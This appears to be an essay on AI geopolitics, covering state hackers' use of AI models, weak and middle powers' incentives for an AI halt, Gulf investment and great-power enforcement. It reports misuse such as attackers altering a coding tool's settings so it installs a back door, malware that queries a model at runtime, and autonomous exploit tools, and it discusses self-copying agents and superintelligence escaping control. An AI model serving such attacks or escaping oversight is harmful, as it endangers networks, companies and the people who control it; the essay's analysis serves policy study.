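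A state can download or steal a dangerous model without ever deciding to build one. By then, the developer that published the weights or failed to guard them has already taken much of the risk. For the next few years, what Iran or North Korea can do with AI will probably depend more on security and release decisions in the United States and China than on how much their own governments fear catastrophe.

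### What their hackers have used AI for

AI companies regularly report how state-backed hackers misuse their products. In January 2025 Google said that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other state's hackers did, mostly for research, translation and writing. According to Ynetnews, by September 2026 one of these groups, APT42, which probably works for the Revolutionary Guards, had expanded its use of AI. Ynet's Hebrew edition adds that the group was also using models to develop attack tools and to try to take apart software licensing systems. Iranian propagandists used models to write detailed prompts for image generators, specifying lighting and skin texture, to make fake people for social media.

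North Korea has used AI to earn money as well as to carry out cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic said that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at large American companies, although they seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without it. Google reported in May 2026 that a North Korean group called APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code worked. In November Google described attacks on cryptocurrency companies in which suspected North Korean hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for access rather than expertise, changing its settings so that it installed a back door when someone started it.

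The Russian cases are less impressive. Hackers attacking Ukrainian organisations used AI to pad their malware with harmless code, apparently to hide what the malware did. One program contained 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time. A pro-Russian propaganda campaign seems to have cloned journalists' voices for fake videos.

Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The count does not measure whether anyone believed the fakes. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new abilities from its models. Google still saw no breakthrough in propaganda in May 2026, but its findings on cyber attacks changed quickly, as the table shows.

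| Google's report | The most advanced use it described |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware that calls on an AI model while running, to change its own behaviour |
| February 2026 | Routine help with research and phishing; no state group using Gemini to automate large parts of an attack |
| May 2026 | Code to exploit a previously unknown flaw, probably written with AI |
| September 2026 | A theft of thousands of passwords and keys that AI helped plan and run in under six hours; no fully autonomous attacks yet |
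| November 2026 | A tool that finds and exploits flaws without a human involved |

The February finding on automation comes from CyberScoop, and the November one comes from Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Criminals were responsible for the May case and probably for the September one, and attackers the newspaper does not identify had used the tool described in November against French websites. So the most advanced attacks in these reports don't clearly come from Iran, North Korea or Russia, though all three could copy the methods.

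The evidence has important gaps because each company sees mainly what happens on its own platform, and none can see a model that hackers run on their own computers. Careful groups are the least likely to appear in the reports. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Google sells security services to customers who worry about such attacks. Their findings could therefore understate what these states do with AI or make ordinary hacking look more novel than it is.

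Even if every report is accurate, none describes a government risking its own country. The hackers chose their targets and wanted money, secrets or influence. The cases are evidence that the three governments will use AI to harm foreigners, which was already fairly clear from their earlier conduct.

### Would they have less to lose?

The argument that these governments have little to lose is based partly on their countries' isolation. Most North Koreans can't use the internet, so a collapse of the world's computer networks would disrupt their lives less than Americans'. Iran cut its population off from the global internet during its war with Israel in June 2025. All three governments resent the US-dominated international order, and a disaster that weakened every country might improve their relative position.

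These states' leaders may also fear being overthrown more than they fear AI accidents. Iran's leaders have twice come under American and Israeli attack since June 2025. When discussing nuclear retaliation in 2018, Putin asked why anyone would need a world without Russia in it. He wanted foreign governments to hear this, so it may have been a bluff.

But being badly off isn't enough to make a catastrophic gamble sensible. In the earlier example, one state can break a halt and be sure to finish first, but doing so carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Even if that state thinks its present situation is as bad as defeat, it should keep the halt if the gap between catastrophe and defeat is more than about 5.7 times the gap between defeat and victory. A weak state has less reason to gamble because it probably wouldn't finish first.

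The claim is convincing only when leaders think a catastrophe would be hardly worse for them than what they already expect. A dictator who believes he will be dead within weeks may be in that position. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, factories and power stations, and many officials and officers ignored him. Saddam Hussein had more to preserve in 1991. As he lost the Gulf War, his troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, but he did not use his chemical weapons against the American-led coalition, probably because he feared for his regime, which lasted another 12 years.

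Leaders in Tehran, Pyongyang and Moscow usually want to survive and expect to. They have built large security services to protect themselves, and a model that escaped human control would threaten them as much as anyone else.

These states are also more vulnerable than you would expect from their isolation. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep Covid out because its hospitals are so poor, and its trade with China fell by about 80% that year. It kept the borders mostly closed for more than three years. This is strong evidence that Kim fears an epidemic and will accept severe economic losses to avoid one.

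Other evidence is less reassuring. The American government believes North Korea and Russia have offensive biological weapons programmes, despite the danger to their own people. In January 2021, during a severe Covid epidemic, Iran's supreme leader at the time, Ali Khamenei, banned imports of American and British vaccines. Like the Soviet leaders who continued their biological weapons programme after the Sverdlovsk leak, such leaders may accept a danger to their people if they feel safe themselves.

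Their cyber defences are often weak too. In December 2023 hackers shut down most of Iran's petrol stations. A cyber attack in July 2025 forced the Russian airline Aeroflot to cancel dozens of flights. In early 2022 a single American hacker repeatedly knocked North Korea's few websites offline because he was angry that its spies had targeted him.

Finally, Iran and North Korea depend on China, which accounts for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade and buys most of Iran's oil. In August 2026 the United States accused an Iranian company of using commercial Chinese satellite images to locate American troops, according to National Herald's *Operation Economic Outcast*. A disaster that ruined China would cut off the trade and technology that both governments need, and Beijing might end its support if it could trace a disaster to them.

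### Cyber weapons and systems that nobody controls

Whether these states would build or allow such models depends heavily on the kind of model. Weaker states have less to lose from models used as cyber weapons. A government can aim a cyber weapon at a particular company or power grid and stop the attack when it has what it wants. The United States has far more to protect online than North Korea does. Punishment has also been bearable. In August 2026 the United States imposed sanctions over Iranian cyber attacks, and the FBI had recently charged eight Iranians with attacking energy companies, hospitals and government offices. Iran was already under heavy sanctions, so the new ones probably did little to change its calculations.

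But governments can also misjudge what they control. In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The victims included petrol stations in China and the interior ministry in Russia, although these countries are North Korea's two most important partners. A month later Russian military hackers released another self-spreading program, NotPetya, against Ukraine. It spread around the world, caused about $10 billion in damage by an American estimate, and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft.

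Neither government had to want a worldwide outbreak. Each may have expected the software to stay closer to its target, or not have thought much about how far it would spread. An isolated state with few independent experts might make the same mistake with an AI agent that can copy itself, and so carelessly cause a catastrophe that its leaders would never knowingly choose.

Countries would be almost equally exposed to a superintelligence outside human control. A country with few computers would still need food, fuel and a government, and no leader could expect isolation to protect him for long. Iran and North Korea have as much reason as the United States to avoid such a system, if their leaders believe it is possible. It is unclear whether they do. In public they have mostly talked about AI as a tool for weapons, policing and economic growth.

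### Countries with no chance of winning

Most states can't compete for the lead in AI. Many are rich, stable and friendly to at least one great power, and they may have the strongest reasons to want a halt. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, a state that can't win a winner-takes-all race gains nothing from it but would share in any catastrophe, so it should prefer a halt however unlikely the catastrophe is.

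*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* reaches a similar conclusion about middle powers, countries such as Canada or Japan that have influence but can't dominate. It predicts that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage will keep growing. A middle power might then ally with one superpower and hope its ally wins, keeps control of its AI and respects the middle power's independence. The sequel, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, calls this strategy "Vassal's Wager" and proposes an alternative.

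Under that proposal, middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the United States or China. It has four main parts:

- Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them.
- Penalties increase as an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation.
- All members impose each penalty together, so that no single country bears the retaliation.
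- In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would only just reach both thresholds. But India's guidelines put "innovation over restraint", and European governments rely on American protection and software. The United States could also break up the coalition by offering one member a better deal than the others. The claim of self-defence is also legally doubtful, because the UN Charter refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one in any ordinary sense.

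The proposal's supporters accept that timing is critical. Even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that already believed it was close to superintelligence and total victory.

A few middle powers have more direct leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. They could delay the leading AI projects by withholding supplies, though the superpowers would respond by building their own supply chains. So far they have used this leverage mostly to help one side. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and it has not tried to slow American companies.

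Other writers advise middle powers to make the most of a race they can't stop. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting…*, Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence and says the United States could end up with nearly all of the world's economic output. It recommends that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help the United States beat China and use the influence this gives them. If they all did so, the race would speed up, and each would still have to trust the winner. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, more modestly suggests that small groups of countries combine their strengths and give up on complete independence in AI. That might make them harder to bully, but it wouldn't protect them from an American or Chinese system that escaped.

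Staying neutral may be difficult too. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* observes that officials in both superpowers still disagree about what winning would mean. That disagreement makes it harder for other countries to judge what their allies will demand of them.

### Why Gulf states invest anyway

Gulf states are investing in AI, which is surprising if countries that can't win the race to build it should prefer a halt. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, with OpenAI among its users. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped fund Stargate in the United States, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

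These governments have money and cheap energy, and they need income to replace oil revenue. They probably also hope that hosting American data centres will give the United States a reason to defend them. Each can also argue that refusing would achieve little, because the companies would find investors and sites elsewhere.

The formula can explain this choice if the investor country expects the winner to share. Suppose that losing safely is worth 0.7 to that country, because it owns part of the winning companies, and that the present is worth 0.5. If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, the country should prefer the race only if it thinks C is below about 0.6, which would be a rather mild catastrophe. If the risk is 1%, it should prefer the race even if it thinks C is as high as 19. Gulf investment therefore makes much more sense for governments that expect the winner to share generously and think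 catastrophe is unlikely than for governments that take a 15% risk seriously.

Iran has already threatened these states over their hosting. In October 2026 its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran might attack data centres and undersea cables if the United States or Israel struck again. Days later the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and funds in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that helped in attacks on Iran, according to *Iranian official urges against AI warfare* (Berman, 2026). The threatened attacks resemble the sabotage that MAIM's supporters propose, but Iran objected to how its enemies use AI, not to the danger of losing control of it. If the threats discourage investment, it will be because they make data centres expensive to protect.

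### Would Beijing and Washington stop a weaker state?

Neither the United States nor China has announced what it would do if a weaker country tried to build or steal a catastrophically capable model, and they have no publicly known joint policy. For now, stopping such a country from training one mostly means denying it chips. The United States already does this to Iran, North Korea and Russia through sanctions. China may matter more, because Russian companies now look to it for supplies and it could refuse to sell. In May 2026, Putin and Xi instead promised closer cooperation on AI.

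Other measures would depend on the target. The United States and Israel have bombed Iran over its nuclear programme, so an Iranian AI project would face a credible threat of force. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, which makes attacking either much more dangerous. Against them, the great powers would have to rely on sanctions, covert sabotage and better protection of their own models.

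MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would either bring other developers into the agreement or suppress them. The two countries have good reasons to cooperate, since an escaped system could harm them both wherever it was built. They would also give up much less by keeping dangerous models from others than by limiting their own, as was the case with nuclear weapons.

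They also have reasons not to. An Iranian or North Korean cyber attack on American companies needn't hurt China, and may even distract the United States, its rival. China also wants its neighbours to remain stable. In 2017 it voted for severe UN sanctions on North Korea after a series of missile and nuclear tests, but it has since enforced them loosely, probably because it fears a collapse on its border more than North Korean bombs. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, and China abstained.

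So cooperation seems most likely against a weaker state that might lose control of a very powerful system or help spread a disease, and least likely against one that uses AI for spying and theft. These states are also furthest from being able to create the first kind of danger, though that could change as AI becomes cheaper to build. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* warns that better algorithms and chips might, within a few years, make superintelligence possible with so few resources that nobody could monitor the work. Controls on chips would then offer little protection, and the United States and China would have to persuade many more governments, including hostile ones, that their own projects endangered them.
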